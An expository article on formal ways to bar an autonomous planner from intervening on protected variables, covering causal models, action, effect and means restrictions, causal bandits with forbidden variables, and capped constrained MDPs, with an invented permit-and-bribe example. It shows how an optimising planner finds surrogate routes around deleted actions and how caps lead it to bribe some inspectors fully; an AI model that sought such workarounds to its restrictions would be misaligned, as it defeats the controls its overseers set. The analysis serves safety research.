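# Limiting which causal variables an autonomous planner may intervene on

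## Causes, interventions and three ways to put a variable off limits

A planner is a system that chooses actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal. Examples include chess programs, route finders, and software agents that book travel, buy supplies or file applications for a company. A planner acts on behalf of a principal, a person or body that may correct or stop it. The planner pursues its goal by changing causes in the world, but its designers usually want it to leave some causes alone, such as what a customer believes, how a court decides, or what the principal will instruct it to do next. A protected variable is one that the designers have marked as off limits.

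Writing a goal that scores bad outcomes badly is often hard, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains. A system that recommends articles or videos can do well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the preferences they already had. To correct this through the goal, somebody would have to write down which preferences users ought to have. There may be no defensible ranking of political opinions, and even if there were, it might be wrong to build one into a machine. In other cases the obstacle is legal, because deliberately moving an asset's price may be market manipulation, whatever price the planner is aiming for. A plain prohibition, "do not intervene on Z", is therefore appealing, but it has at least three meanings, and telling them apart takes some causal theory.

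### Causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable of interest, that together generate the state of a system. In the standard definition, which Park and Lee (2026) restate in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, the model has four parts. The first is the set of variables inside the model. The second is a set of outside variables, or noise, whose values come from factors beyond the model. The third is a set of mechanisms, one for each inside variable. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from its direct causes and its share of the noise: V = f(direct causes of V, noise of V). The fourth is a probability distribution over the noise, which is the source of all the uncertainty in the model.

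A directed graph can represent the equations, with a node for each inside variable and an arrow from V to W whenever V is an input to W's mechanism. The graph carries less information than the equations. An arrow from V to W means only that V may directly affect W, while a missing arrow means that V is not an input to W's mechanism. A causal influence diagram adds nodes for a planner's decisions and for what it is trying to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to find the variables that a planner has reason to control.

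Computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x. The intervention replaces X's mechanism with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism, and the distribution of the noise, unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of X. The operation assumes that the mechanisms are autonomous, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability* describes as meaning that any of them can be disrupted without disrupting the rest. The usual example is a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so the needle is a good guide to the weather. Pushing the needle by hand cuts it off from the air pressure and has no effect on whether a storm comes.

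Observational data can even make the worse intervention look better. Park and Lee describe a clinic with two treatments, X = 0 and X = 1, where a number U, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, represents each patient's age. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everybody else. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 − ηX, where η is a constant between 0 and 0.4, here set to 0.1. In the clinic's records, 37.5% of the patients who received treatment 1 recovered, and none of those who received treatment 0 did. Yet 40% would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, against 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. The records mislead because physicians gave treatment 0 only to patients whom neither treatment would have cured.

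A planner that relied on the records would choose the worse treatment. It needs the distribution of recovery under do(X = 0) and under do(X = 1). It could learn these by trial and error, but Pearl (2019) points out in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* that a system that learns this way can predict the consequences only of interventions it has tried. Predicting the consequences of an untried intervention requires a causal model.

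Beyond seeing and doing, a third kind of question involves what Park and Lee label "imagining". An example is whether treatment 0 would have worked for a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. In the clinic model with η = 0.1, this patient's U must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, and treatment 0 cures patients with U below 0.4, so it would have worked with probability 0.2. One of the three readings of "do not intervene on Z" depends on such counterfactual questions.

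### Setting a value and nudging a mechanism

do(X = x) is a drastic sort of intervention. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, contrast it with a milder one. A "structural" or hard intervention determines the target variable by itself, whatever the variable's usual causes are doing. A "parametric" or soft intervention changes how the target depends on its causes but leaves those causes at work. Their illustration is income. A researcher could in principle assign people incomes at random, which would cut income loose from education and family background. Or the researcher could add $10,000 a year to whatever each person already earns, and then education and background go on mattering as before. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the soft intervention as the general notion and the hard one as a special case of it.

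For many protected variables the soft kind is the one to worry about. Eberhardt and Scheines report an argument by Campbell that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state. One can make a person believe something, but the belief will still depend on that person's earlier beliefs and experiences; and if it somehow does not, it is questionable whether the same person is still there to hold it. If this is right, a rule that forbids only do(Z = z), where Z is somebody's opinion, forbids nothing that anyone could do. Flattery, threats and selective evidence all work by shifting the way an opinion forms. So an intervention, for the purpose of a prohibition, has to be any action that sets a variable, or changes how its value comes about, from outside its usual causes. (Which causes of an opinion are the usual ones, and so what counts as influencing a person, is a further and harder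 matter.)

### Direct interventions and effects that arrive by way of something else

Most actions reach a variable through other variables. Nobody sets a cholesterol level; people change their diet, and the diet changes the cholesterol, which may in turn change how long they live. Pearl uses this case and that of cigarette taxes, which can affect cancer rates by affecting smoking. Real actions of this sort are often unreliable, and they may have side effects that the ideal do(X = x) lacks. But suppose that an action I affects an outcome Y only through X, and that no hidden common cause links X and Y. Then the effect of the action is a weighted average:

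E[Y | do(I)] = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) · E[Y | do(X = x)]

The formula multiplies the probability that the action leads to each value of X by the effect that value would have on Y, then adds up the results.

*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines a decision as a direct intervention on X if X responds to it and everything else responds to it only through X. More exactly, in every possible state of the world, if two options would leave X at the same value, they must also leave every other variable at the same value. Suppose a physician pays a patient to take a treatment. A small payment is a direct intervention on whether the patient takes the treatment, because it affects the patient's health only by getting the treatment taken. A large payment may not be, because the patient might spend the money on better health care. Giving a drug without the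 patient's knowledge is a direct intervention on whether the patient takes it if the drug is truly effective and has no placebo effect, but not if it has only a placebo effect. Whether an action is a direct intervention therefore depends on the causal relations around it as well as on the action.

That definition suits an experimenter, who wants to change one thing and watch what follows. A prohibition based on it would perversely forbid a small bribe but allow one large enough to change the recipient's life in other ways. Prohibitions need a looser definition, in which an action acts directly on Z if it is an input to Z's mechanism, so that changing the action could change Z even with every other variable in the model held fixed. In the graph, this is an arrow from the decision straight to Z.

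Even this looser notion depends on which variables the model includes. When a modeller drops an intermediate variable from a graph, the path through it becomes a single arrow. Park and Lee state this step as part of a general rule for projecting a graph onto fewer variables. The same press campaign sways an official indirectly in a model that includes the newspapers and directly in a model that leaves them out.

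### Action, effect and means

"Do not intervene on Z" can now mean any of the following.

An action restriction is a rule that the planner may not act directly on Z. The closest problem in the technical literature is in *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2019), where a learner repeatedly chooses interventions on a causal system but cannot intervene on some variables. The learner is unable to act on those variables, whereas the planner would be forbidden to, but both limits remove the same options, and both allow Z to change when another variable is acted on.

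An effect restriction bars the planner's actions from changing Z, or from changing it more than a little, by any route. It needs a baseline against which to measure the change, such as what would happen if the planner did nothing.

A means restriction forbids the planner from reaching its goal by changing Z, but allows it to change Z as a side effect.

A domestic example shows how much these differ. Mia wants to eat breakfast alone at seven. Her flatmate Ben sets his alarm for 6:45 and is always in the kitchen by seven, and he has asked her to leave his alarm alone. She could reset the alarm while he sleeps. She could tell him, truthfully, that his early train has been cancelled, and he would then set the alarm later himself. She could move her breakfast to her own room, and Ben would decide to sleep longer when he heard that he would have the kitchen to himself all morning. She could turn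 the dial on his alarm and then put it back where it was. Or she could go to a café and tell no one.

| What Mia does | Action restriction | Effect restriction | Means restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resets the alarm | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Tells Ben about the train | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Eats in her own room | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| Turns the dial and puts it back | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
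| Goes to a café | allowed | allowed | allowed |

In the row where Mia has breakfast in her own room, her action changes the alarm, but she would have eaten alone even if the alarm had stayed at 6:45, so the change doesn't help her reach her goal. This is a counterfactual test of whether she would still reach her goal if she took the same action but Z kept the value it would have had without that action.

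An effect restriction that tolerates no change forbids everything a means restriction forbids, because the planner cannot benefit from a change that does not occur. The action restriction forbids some of what each of the other two forbids, but not all of it. It is by far the easiest to check, because a designer can enforce it with a list of direct actions. An effect restriction requires predictions of what each action would do to Z, and a means restriction also requires the counterfactual.

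Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, arrive at nearly the same division between means and effects from moral philosophy. They want robots and software to respect Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and they use a structural causal model to define "treated as a means" in two ways. On the narrow definition, an action treats a person as a means if it causes something that both affects that person and causes the goal. On the broad definition, it does so if any consequence of the action affects the person. They test the definitions on the trolley case, in which pulling a lever diverts a tram away from five people and onto one. The five would have been saved even if the one person had survived, so that person is a means only on the broad definition. Lindner and Bentzen think the narrow definition is closer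 to ordinary usage, but they leave the choice to the modeller.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises the moral doctrine that some harms are permissible as side effects but not as means. It proposes a different test, in which an effect is a side effect if the goal is still achievable when the entities involved in that effect are removed. This gives the right answer for a stone thrown at a window, since without the stone the window stays whole. Mia's first option is more awkward. Without the alarm clock, Ben still oversleeps and Mia still eats alone, so the test, at least in this informal version, classes the reset alarm as a side effect. A means restriction needs a test that holds an obstacle, such as the alarm, as it was instead of removing it.

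Whether a planner has obeyed an effect restriction can depend on how its designers measure effects. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin. Choosing heads or tails doesn't change the probability of winning, which is one half either way, but however the coin lands, that choice determines whether the bettor wins. Similarly, a planner could make one official more lenient and another stricter by the same amount, changing the decisions in individual cases without changing the overall approval rate. The planner would then have obeyed a restriction on the overall rate but violated one on individual decisions.

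A rule against changing Z also differs from a rule to keep Z constant. If Ben decides on his own to sleep in on a holiday, the second rule would give Mia a reason to set the clock back. Farquhar and colleagues propose a means restriction, which differs from both rules. The planner may not use Z as a means, but it need not avoid influencing Z or hold it constant. They acknowledge that removing the planner's reason to manipulate Z leads to safe outcomes only if Z is also stable, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They hypothesize that political beliefs may be similar, and they describe proving that a system is stable as an open challenge.

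### The permit example

This example is invented, and its numbers are chosen only for easy arithmetic. A firm wants a permit, worth 10 to it, for a building that has a fault. The protected variable Z is the inspector's opinion of the building, which is either favourable or unfavourable. The inspector issues the permit if and only if the opinion is favourable. The firm's planner must choose one of four actions: repair the fault, bribe the inspector, run a press campaign that sways the inspector, or do nothing.

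Every route to the permit runs through the inspector's opinion, so the weighted average from Pearl applies in its simplest form. A favourable opinion yields the permit with certainty and an unfavourable one never does, which leaves

expected utility of a = 10 · P(Z is favourable | do(a)) − cost of a

| Action | Cost | Probability of approval | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 3 | 0.9 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
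| Bribe the inspector | 1 | 0.95 | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |
| Run a press campaign | 1.5 | 0.85 | 8.5 − 1.5 = 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

An unrestricted planner bribes the inspector. Given its goal, this is the correct choice, because the bribe is the cheapest and surest of the three actions that improve the firm's chances. The goal includes the permit and the costs, but gives no weight to the fault in the building or to how the inspector came to a favourable opinion.

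Repairing the fault is the honest action, but like the bribe it gets the permit by changing the inspector's opinion. It raises the chance of a favourable opinion from 0.2 to 0.9. The repair works through the state of the building, which is what the opinion is supposed to depend on. The press campaign works through the newspapers, and only the bribe has an arrow directly to the opinion. A rule to protect the inspector must separate the repair from the other two actions, and it can't do so using only the structure "action, then opinion, then permit", because all three share it.

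Whether such a rule is worth having depends on whether it stops the firm from influencing the inspector's opinion or only closes one route to doing so, and on whether it still applies in situations nobody listed. A table can list four actions, but a planner with a causal model can evaluate actions no one has tried, and the city may replace its inspector with a committee next year.

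## Removing interventions from the planner's options

The most direct way to impose an action restriction is to delete every direct action on the protected variable and let the planner choose among the rest. Lee and Bareinboim worked out how an optimising learner should then choose, and Park and Lee restated and extended their results in November 2026. Both papers aim to recover as much as possible of the reward lost to the restriction, which is nearly the opposite of what a designer who wants to protect a variable needs.

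### Interventions as arms of a bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know at the start. In each round it receives a random reward from the chosen arm's distribution. Trying an unfamiliar arm provides information but may earn less reward. Regret, the usual measure of failure, is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best arm's average reward and the chosen arm's.

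In a structural causal bandit, each arm is an intervention that sets some group of variables, possibly none, to chosen values. The reward Y cannot be set. The learner is given the causal graph but not the mechanisms or the noise distribution. In the graph, a double-headed arrow V ↔ W means that V and W share a hidden cause. With n binary variables besides the reward, the learner can set each one to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so there are 3ⁿ arms, or 19,683 for nine variables. The graph is often enough to rule out most of them before the first round.

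A set of intervention variables is minimal if no smaller subset of it, with the same values, gives the same expected reward in every model that fits the graph. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → Y, setting X₂ cuts it off from X₁, so setting X₁ as well makes no difference to Y, and {X₁, X₂} is not minimal. The minimal sets are {X₁}, {X₂} and the empty set (no intervention). If X₁ and X₂ are binary, this leaves five of the nine arms. In general, a set is minimal if each of its members has a directed path to Y that avoids all the other members.

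A minimal set is possibly optimal if, in at least one model that fits the graph, its best setting gives a strictly higher expected reward than the best setting of any other minimal set. Suppose that X₂ and Y in the chain share a hidden cause, U. Setting X₂ can then be worse than setting X₁, even though X₂ is closer to the reward. In Park and Lee's example, X₁ and U are fair coin flips, X₂ is 1 when X₁ and U differ, and Y is 1 when X₂ and U differ. If the learner sets X₁ to 1, the two influences of U cancel out and the reward is always 1. If it sets X₂ to either value, the reward is 1 only half the time. In other models with the same graph, setting X₂ is better, so both sets are possibly optimal. The expected reward from doing nothing is a weighted average of the expected rewards for X₁ = 0 and X₁ = 1, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Doing nothing is therefore not possibly optimal,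 which leaves four arms.

The position of the hidden cause affects which sets of interventions can be optimal. In Lee and Bareinboim's main example, diet affects cholesterol, cholesterol affects heart failure, and a hidden cause links diet with heart failure. The possibly optimal sets are now {cholesterol} and the empty set. Diet is excluded because the expected result of any diet is a weighted average of the results of fixing cholesterol at each of its levels, so the best cholesterol level does at least as well as the best diet. The empty set, which means doing nothing, is included because the hidden cause can make an undisturbed system work better than any fixed setting. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2026) gives an extreme case with the same graph. A hidden coin flip determines the first variable, the second copies the first, and the reward is 1 whenever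 the second matches the coin. The reward is therefore 1 every time without intervention, but only half the time under any fixed setting.

A mechanical test determines whether a set of variables is possibly optimal. The first step is to delete all arrows into the set's members, including double-headed ones. The rest of the test considers only the reward and its remaining direct and indirect causes. Among these, a territory is built outward from the reward by adding every variable that a double-headed arrow links to it, then everything downstream of the変territory, until it stops growing. The direct causes of the territory that lie outside it form its border. The set is possibly optimal exactly when it equals this border. In the diet graph, testing {diet} deletes the arrows into diet, including its hidden link with heart failure. The territory is then heart failure alone and its border is cholesterol,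 so {diet} fails. Testing the empty set deletes nothing, so the territory takes in diet through the hidden link, and then cholesterol, which is downstream of diet. No variable is left outside to form a border, so the empty set passes.

### Projecting the forbidden variable out of the graph

Now suppose the learner cannot set cholesterol. Crossing off every set that contains cholesterol gives the correct new list of minimal sets, because whether a set has redundant members doesn't depend on which other arms are available. This doesn't work for possibly optimal sets. Crossing off {cholesterol} leaves only the empty set, so the learner would conclude that it should do nothing. But diet was missing from the list only because setting cholesterol did at least as well. Without that option, changing diet may be the best remaining intervention.

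The correct procedure removes the forbidden variable from the graph and then draws up a new list. Call the variable W. Each child Q of W has a mechanism that takes W as an input, and the procedure replaces that input with W's own mechanism:

new mechanism of Q = f_Q(other causes of Q, f_W(causes of W, noise of W), noise of Q)

Q now responds directly to whatever used to cause W. The new graph therefore has an arrow from V to Q wherever the old one had a directed path from V to Q through removed variables only. Two remaining variables get a double-headed arrow if some hidden cause reaches both along directed paths whose intermediate variables have all been removed. If W had two children, for example, W's noise is now a hidden cause of both. The learner then applies the ordinary test for possible optimality to the smaller graph.

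In the diet graph, the projection produces an arrow from diet to heart failure and keeps the double-headed arrow between them. The possibly optimal sets are then {diet} and the empty set. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) gives an example of how new double-headed arrows arise. A patient's age affects both the treatment and the outcome, and nobody can change it. Once the projection removes age from the graph, age acts as a hidden cause of both, so the learner has to consider setting the treatment as well as not intervening.

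Crossing off the sets that contain a forbidden variable can leave a badly wrong list of possibly optimal interventions. Lee and Bareinboim give a graph with three variables, A, B and C, and a reward, where the possibly optimal sets are {A}, {A, C} and the empty set. If A is off limits, crossing off leaves only the empty set. Projection gives {B}, {C} and the empty set, and neither {B} nor {C} was on the original list.

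They prove that the new list contains exactly the sets that could be optimal. Substituting one mechanism into another changes no reward distribution under any permitted intervention, so the list omits none of these sets. Conversely, any model of the smaller graph can be expanded into a model of the original one by having the restored variable encode its inputs and its children decode them. Park and Lee note that this second step requires freedom to choose how many values the restored variable has. An inspector's opinion with only two values, for example, may have too few to encode its inputs. In that case the list may include a set that could never be optimal, but it still contains the best permitted action.

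Another three-variable model by Park and Lee gives a numerical example of the difference. It has the structure of the diet graph, with X₁ in place of diet and X₂ in place of cholesterol. The best intervention is X₂ = 1, with an average reward of 0.55. If the planner may not intervene on X₂, the crossed-off list leaves only doing nothing, which has an average reward of 0.4375. The projected graph also allows X₁ = 1. This intervention affects the reward through X₂, which then equals 1 three times out of four, so the average reward is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525.

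### The best surrogate

A surrogate intervention is a permitted action on another variable that has much the same result as the forbidden one. Lee and Bareinboim want to find surrogates, such as a change of diet that lowers cholesterol. But if a variable is off limits for safety, the same procedure searches for the best way around the prohibition. Its central guarantee is that its list of actions always includes the best permitted one, which may well be the one that moves the protected variable most. The projected graph omits that variable, so a planner that chose its actions from this graph alone would have no information about how far each one moves it.

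In the diet graph, the crossed-off list would have kept the learner from intervening on anything, but only by luck. If C is the protected variable in the graph with A, B and C, crossing off leaves {A} on the list, even though A is a direct cause of C. Crossing off also removes harmless actions as readily as harmful ones.

One measure of how much deletion accomplishes is the share of the unrestricted planner's gain over doing nothing that a restricted planner can still achieve. The table shows this share for two published models and for the permit example. The averages in the first row follow from Lee and Bareinboim's equations for their simulation of the diet graph.

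| Model | Doing nothing | Best permitted action | Best action without the limit | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet graph, Lee and Bareinboim | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Three-variable model, Park and Lee | 0.4375 | 0.525 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Permit example without the bribe | 2 | 7 | 8.5 | 77% |

The share of the planner's possible gain that the restriction removes depends on how reliably the permitted actions can set the forbidden variable, and on how good the outcome is when nobody intervenes. In the diet simulation, changing the diet gives cholesterol the intended value 60% of the time, compared with 50% without intervention. The restriction removes most of the possible gain in that simulation, but less than a quarter in the other two cases.

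In the permit example, deleting the bribe leaves the press campaign with an expected utility of 7, the repair with 6 and doing nothing with 2, so the planner runs the campaign. The firm's expected utility is 1.5 lower than with the bribe. The inspector is still nearly as likely to be misled, because the chance of forming a favourable opinion of a faulty building falls only from 0.95 to 0.85. If the firm did nothing, that chance would be 0.2.

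Projection doesn't mark the repair as the honest action, because the smaller graph has the same kind of arrow to the permit from the state of the building as from the newspapers. Deleting the campaign as well would make the planner choose the repair, but only if somebody had thought of press campaigns beforehand. The outcome also depends on what the campaign costs. If it cost more than 2.5 instead of 1.5, the planner would repair the building, and the restriction would seem to have worked although it was no stronger. Bandits are a clear example of a more general problem, which is that planners tend to replace a blocked plan with a similar one.

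Deleting an action can still be useful. Bribery may be wrong whatever it leads to, and a firm may have good reason to rule it out even if the inspector ends up equally misled. Deleting the actions that directly change the protected variable also protects it completely if none of the permitted actions can affect it. Whether they can depends on the causal graph, and the designers would have to establish that separately.

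### Learning what the forbidden intervention would do

Achieving the result of a forbidden intervention is one problem, and finding out what that intervention would do is another. Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Causal Inference by Surrogate Experiments*, deal with the latter. Let Z be the variable that nobody may set, and S the variables that are open to experiment. They ask when experiments on S are enough to determine the effect of do(Z = z) on an outcome Y. They call the effect z-identifiable if the observational data, together with the results of experiments on S and its subsets, fix it uniquely in every model that fits the graph. (The z in the name is their letter for the accessible variables, written S here.)

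Their condition is both necessary and sufficient. The effect is z-identifiable if and only if observational data alone determine it, or some subset S′ of S meets two requirements:

- every directed path from S′ to Y passes through Z; and
- observational data would determine the effect in the graph that results from deleting all arrows into S′.

Their first example again involves diet (S), cholesterol (Z) and heart disease (Y), in that causal order, but the hidden causes differ. One links diet with cholesterol and the other links diet with heart disease. Observation alone cannot determine the effect of cholesterol on heart disease. Diet affects cholesterol and shares a hidden cause with heart disease, so cholesterol and heart disease would be associated even if cholesterol did no harm. Comparing people who eat the same diet removes that association but creates a new one, because the two hidden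 causes are no longer independent among those people.

An experiment that assigns diets at random deletes every arrow into diet, and both hidden links go with them. The effect then follows in two steps:

P(y | do(z)) = P(y | do(z), do(s)) = P(y | z, do(s))

The first equality holds because diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol, which is fixed at z. The second holds because, once diet is random, nothing hidden connects cholesterol with heart disease, so observing a cholesterol level is as informative as setting it. The researchers would look at the people assigned to diet s whose cholesterol turned out to be z, and record the fraction who have heart disease. That is the rate they would see if they could set everybody's cholesterol to z. A single diet is enough in principle, though they may need several to get enough people at each cholesterol level.

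Small changes to the graph can break either requirement. If diet also affects heart disease other than through cholesterol, the first requirement fails. If a hidden cause directly affects both cholesterol and heart disease, the second fails, because assigning diets at random doesn't remove that link.

The permit example meets both requirements. A press campaign affects the permit only through the inspector's opinion, and no hidden cause connects the opinion with the permit. A planner that is forbidden to bribe anyone could therefore vary its campaigns and learn how much a favourable opinion raises the chance of getting the permit. An action restriction allows these experiments, even though each one influences the inspector's opinion.

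Keeping the planner ignorant of what the forbidden intervention does probably would not help. Pearl (2014), in *Is Scientific Knowledge Useful for Policy Analysis?*, supposes that researchers know precisely how smoking affects cancer and asks whether they can then predict the effect of a cigarette tax. In general they cannot. For instance, if communities with high cigarette taxes also tend to eat better, knowing the effect of smoking is not enough to determine the effect of the tax. Exceptions include cases where all the relationships are linear, where smoking has no effect on cancer, or where the policy always enforces the change in behaviour. Outside such cases, a planner cannot calculate the value of the surrogate from the value of the forbidden intervention alone. It also does not need to know the value of the forbidden intervention, since a bandit learner can try the surrogate and see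 what reward it gets.

### Learning about surrogates from other data

The learner may not even need to try it. In Lee and Bareinboim's diet graph, where the hidden cause links diet (X) with heart failure (Y) and cholesterol (Z) lies between them, the effect of changing the diet follows from observation alone:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) P(x′)

The first factor is how cholesterol varies with diet. The inner sum is the effect of cholesterol on heart failure, adjusted for diet. The learner can estimate every quantity on the right from rounds in which it did nothing. The formula requires data on cholesterol, the one variable that the learner cannot set. After the actions on a protected variable are deleted, the planner can still observe that variable, which can help it evaluate its surrogates.

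Lee and Bareinboim added this sharing of data between arms to two standard bandit algorithms and tested them on three simulated systems in which some variables were off limits. They repeated each test 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds per run. The table gives the average total regret for Thompson sampling, one of the two algorithms, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far.

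| System | Off limits | All permitted arms | Possibly optimal arms only | Possibly optimal arms with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet graph | cholesterol | 44.40 | 44.40 | 29.08 |
| A, B, C and reward | A | 183.15 | 93.53 | 50.29 |
| Five variables and reward | A and C | 313.39 | 161.54 | 121.54 |

In the diet graph, the first two figures match because every permitted arm is possibly optimal. In the largest system, projection cut the number of arms from 27 to 15. These results mean that a planner with a correct causal graph loses less reward while it finds the best permitted action. That helps somebody looking for the right diet, but not necessarily somebody protecting a variable, because the best permitted action may be a surrogate for the forbidden one.

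Park and Lee add data from other environments, including some where the forbidden intervention is allowed. For example, a laboratory might directly control a biological process that a doctor can influence only through treatment. Because lifting a restriction can never lower the best attainable reward, they use the best unrestricted reward as an upper bound on the reward from any permitted intervention.

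One experiment has three variables and a reward, and the learner can set B but not A or C. It receives observational data from one environment and the results of experiments on C from another. Its three arms are doing nothing, B = 0 and B = 1, with true average rewards of 0.0883, 0.0654 and 0.0914. The data show that the forbidden combination A = 1 and C = 1 would earn 0.096, so no permitted arm can earn more. This lowers the upper bound on the reward from 0.1451 to 0.096 for B = 0 and from 0.1004 to 0.096 for B = 1. It rules out none of the three arms, but the learner starts with a lower estimate of what B = 0, the worst of them, could earn. By the measure used earlier, the learner in this system keeps about 40% of the gain it would have without the restriction.

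A larger experiment has five variables and a reward, with two of the variables off limits, which leaves the learner 27 permitted arms. Projection reduces them to 7, and the outside data reduce them to 4. This is awkward for a safety restriction, because forbidding an intervention where the planner operates does not stop it from using what others learned by performing that intervention elsewhere.

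The 2019 algorithms came with no guarantee on regret. In *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, Elahi and colleagues prove that the average regret per round of their version of Thompson sampling shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Their proof applies to graphs without hidden causes and allows the learner to see some facts about each case before it chooses.

In *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, Elahi and colleagues use the projection for a different purpose, in systems with several rewards. Their algorithm looks for variables that share a hidden cause with a reward they influence, since setting such a variable can make that reward worse. It treats these variables as off limits and projects them out, which leaves a set of variables worth setting. Elahi and colleagues also consider a learner that must keep one reward above a threshold while it maximises another.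 In their example, setting a variable to 0 gives average rewards of 0 and 1, setting it to 1 gives 0.5 and 0, and doing nothing gives 0.25 and 0.25. Suppose the first reward must average at least 0.25. Doing nothing satisfies this constraint and gives 0.25 on the second reward, the most any single arm can give within the constraint. Tossing a fair coin between the two settings also satisfies it and gives 0.5. A constraint of this form limits an average outcome however the planner reaches it, which deleting actions cannot do.

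## Capping the expected effect on a protected variable

A cap on the expected change in a protected variable Z is a lenient effect restriction. It covers every causal path to Z in the planner's model, but it lets the planner change Z as long as the expected change stays within a budget.

The usual setting for plans with many steps is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s and the planner takes an action a. The planner receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total. The constrained version, the subject of Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d:

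maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

To protect a variable Z, the designers define a cost that measures changes to Z. The cost could be 1 for every step at which Z differs from its initial value, or it could be the distance between Z and some baseline. It should never be negative, because otherwise opposite changes to two officials' decisions could cancel out.

### Solving the capped problem

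The problem becomes simple once it is about visits instead of policies. Let x(s, a), the occupancy measure, be the expected discounted number of times that the planner takes action a in state s. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the best policy comes from a linear programme:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where every x(s, a) ≥ 0, subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d; and
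- for every state s′, Σₐ′ x(s′, a′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

Here μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The second condition ensures that every visit to a state is either a start there or a transition into it. Dividing x(s, a) by its total over all actions in s gives the probability with which the planner should take action a in s.

Learning algorithms more often use the Lagrangian form, which puts a price λ on the cost:

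minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − d)

The algorithm improves the policy using the current weight on changes to the protected variable, raising the weight while the expected change is above the cap and lowering it while the change is below. If the designers use a penalty instead, they fix the weight themselves and accept whatever amount of change results.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why choosing the right penalty weight λ is not enough by itself. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, and every such process has a deterministic optimal policy. Under a cap, the best policy may have to randomise. At the right λ, several policies tie, some over the cap and some under it, and nothing in the penalised reward favours the mixture that meets the cap exactly.

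*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for a broad class of finite processes with K caps on long-run average costs, the planner never needs to randomise in more than K states. Designers may still dislike a planner that randomises, since its decisions are hard to account for. But a deterministic planner may do much worse, and even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the caps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

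### The permit example under a cap

In the permit example, let the expected effect of an action be the amount by which it raises the probability of a favourable opinion above 0.2, the probability if the firm does nothing. Let the cap be 0.35.

| Action | Cost | Gain in expected utility over doing nothing | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 0.70 | 4 | 5.71 |
| Bribe the inspector | 0.75 | 6.5 | 8.67 |
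| Run a press campaign | 0.65 | 5 | 7.69 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | – |

Every action except doing nothing has an expected effect above the cap of 0.35, so a planner that may not randomise does nothing and gets a utility of 2. A planner that may randomise uses the bribe, which adds the most utility per unit of effect. It bribes with probability 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected utility is 2 + 0.47 × 6.5, or about 5.03. The right penalty per unit of effect is 8.67, at which bribing and doing nothing are both worth 2.

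The average effect on the inspector is 0.35, as the cap requires, but no individual inspector experiences an effect of that size. A firm with a hundred applications would bribe about 47 inspectors, each as thoroughly as an unrestricted planner would, and leave the other 53 alone. Tightening the cap makes bribes less frequent but no milder.

No budget leads the planner to choose the repair. Between 0 and 0.75 the planner always mixes bribing with doing nothing, and above 0.75 it always bribes. Of the three actions, the repair yields the least utility per unit of change in the inspector's opinion, because it is expensive and changes that opinion a lot. The cap counts this honest persuasion the same as corruption. Deleting the bribe as well doesn't help much, because the planner then runs the campaign with probability 0.54, for an expected utility of 4.69.

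### Caps that hold more often than on average

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven kinds of cap. Some limit the total cost over a whole run and others limit the cost at each step, and the limit may have to hold on average, with high probability or with certainty. A limit at every step stops a planner from saving its budget for one large change, but if that limit is on an average, the planner can still randomise within each step.

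The permit example has only one step, so only the second distinction matters there. In the middle row, the designers accept a one-in-ten chance that an action exceeds the limit.

| Limit on the cost c of the chosen action | Best policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
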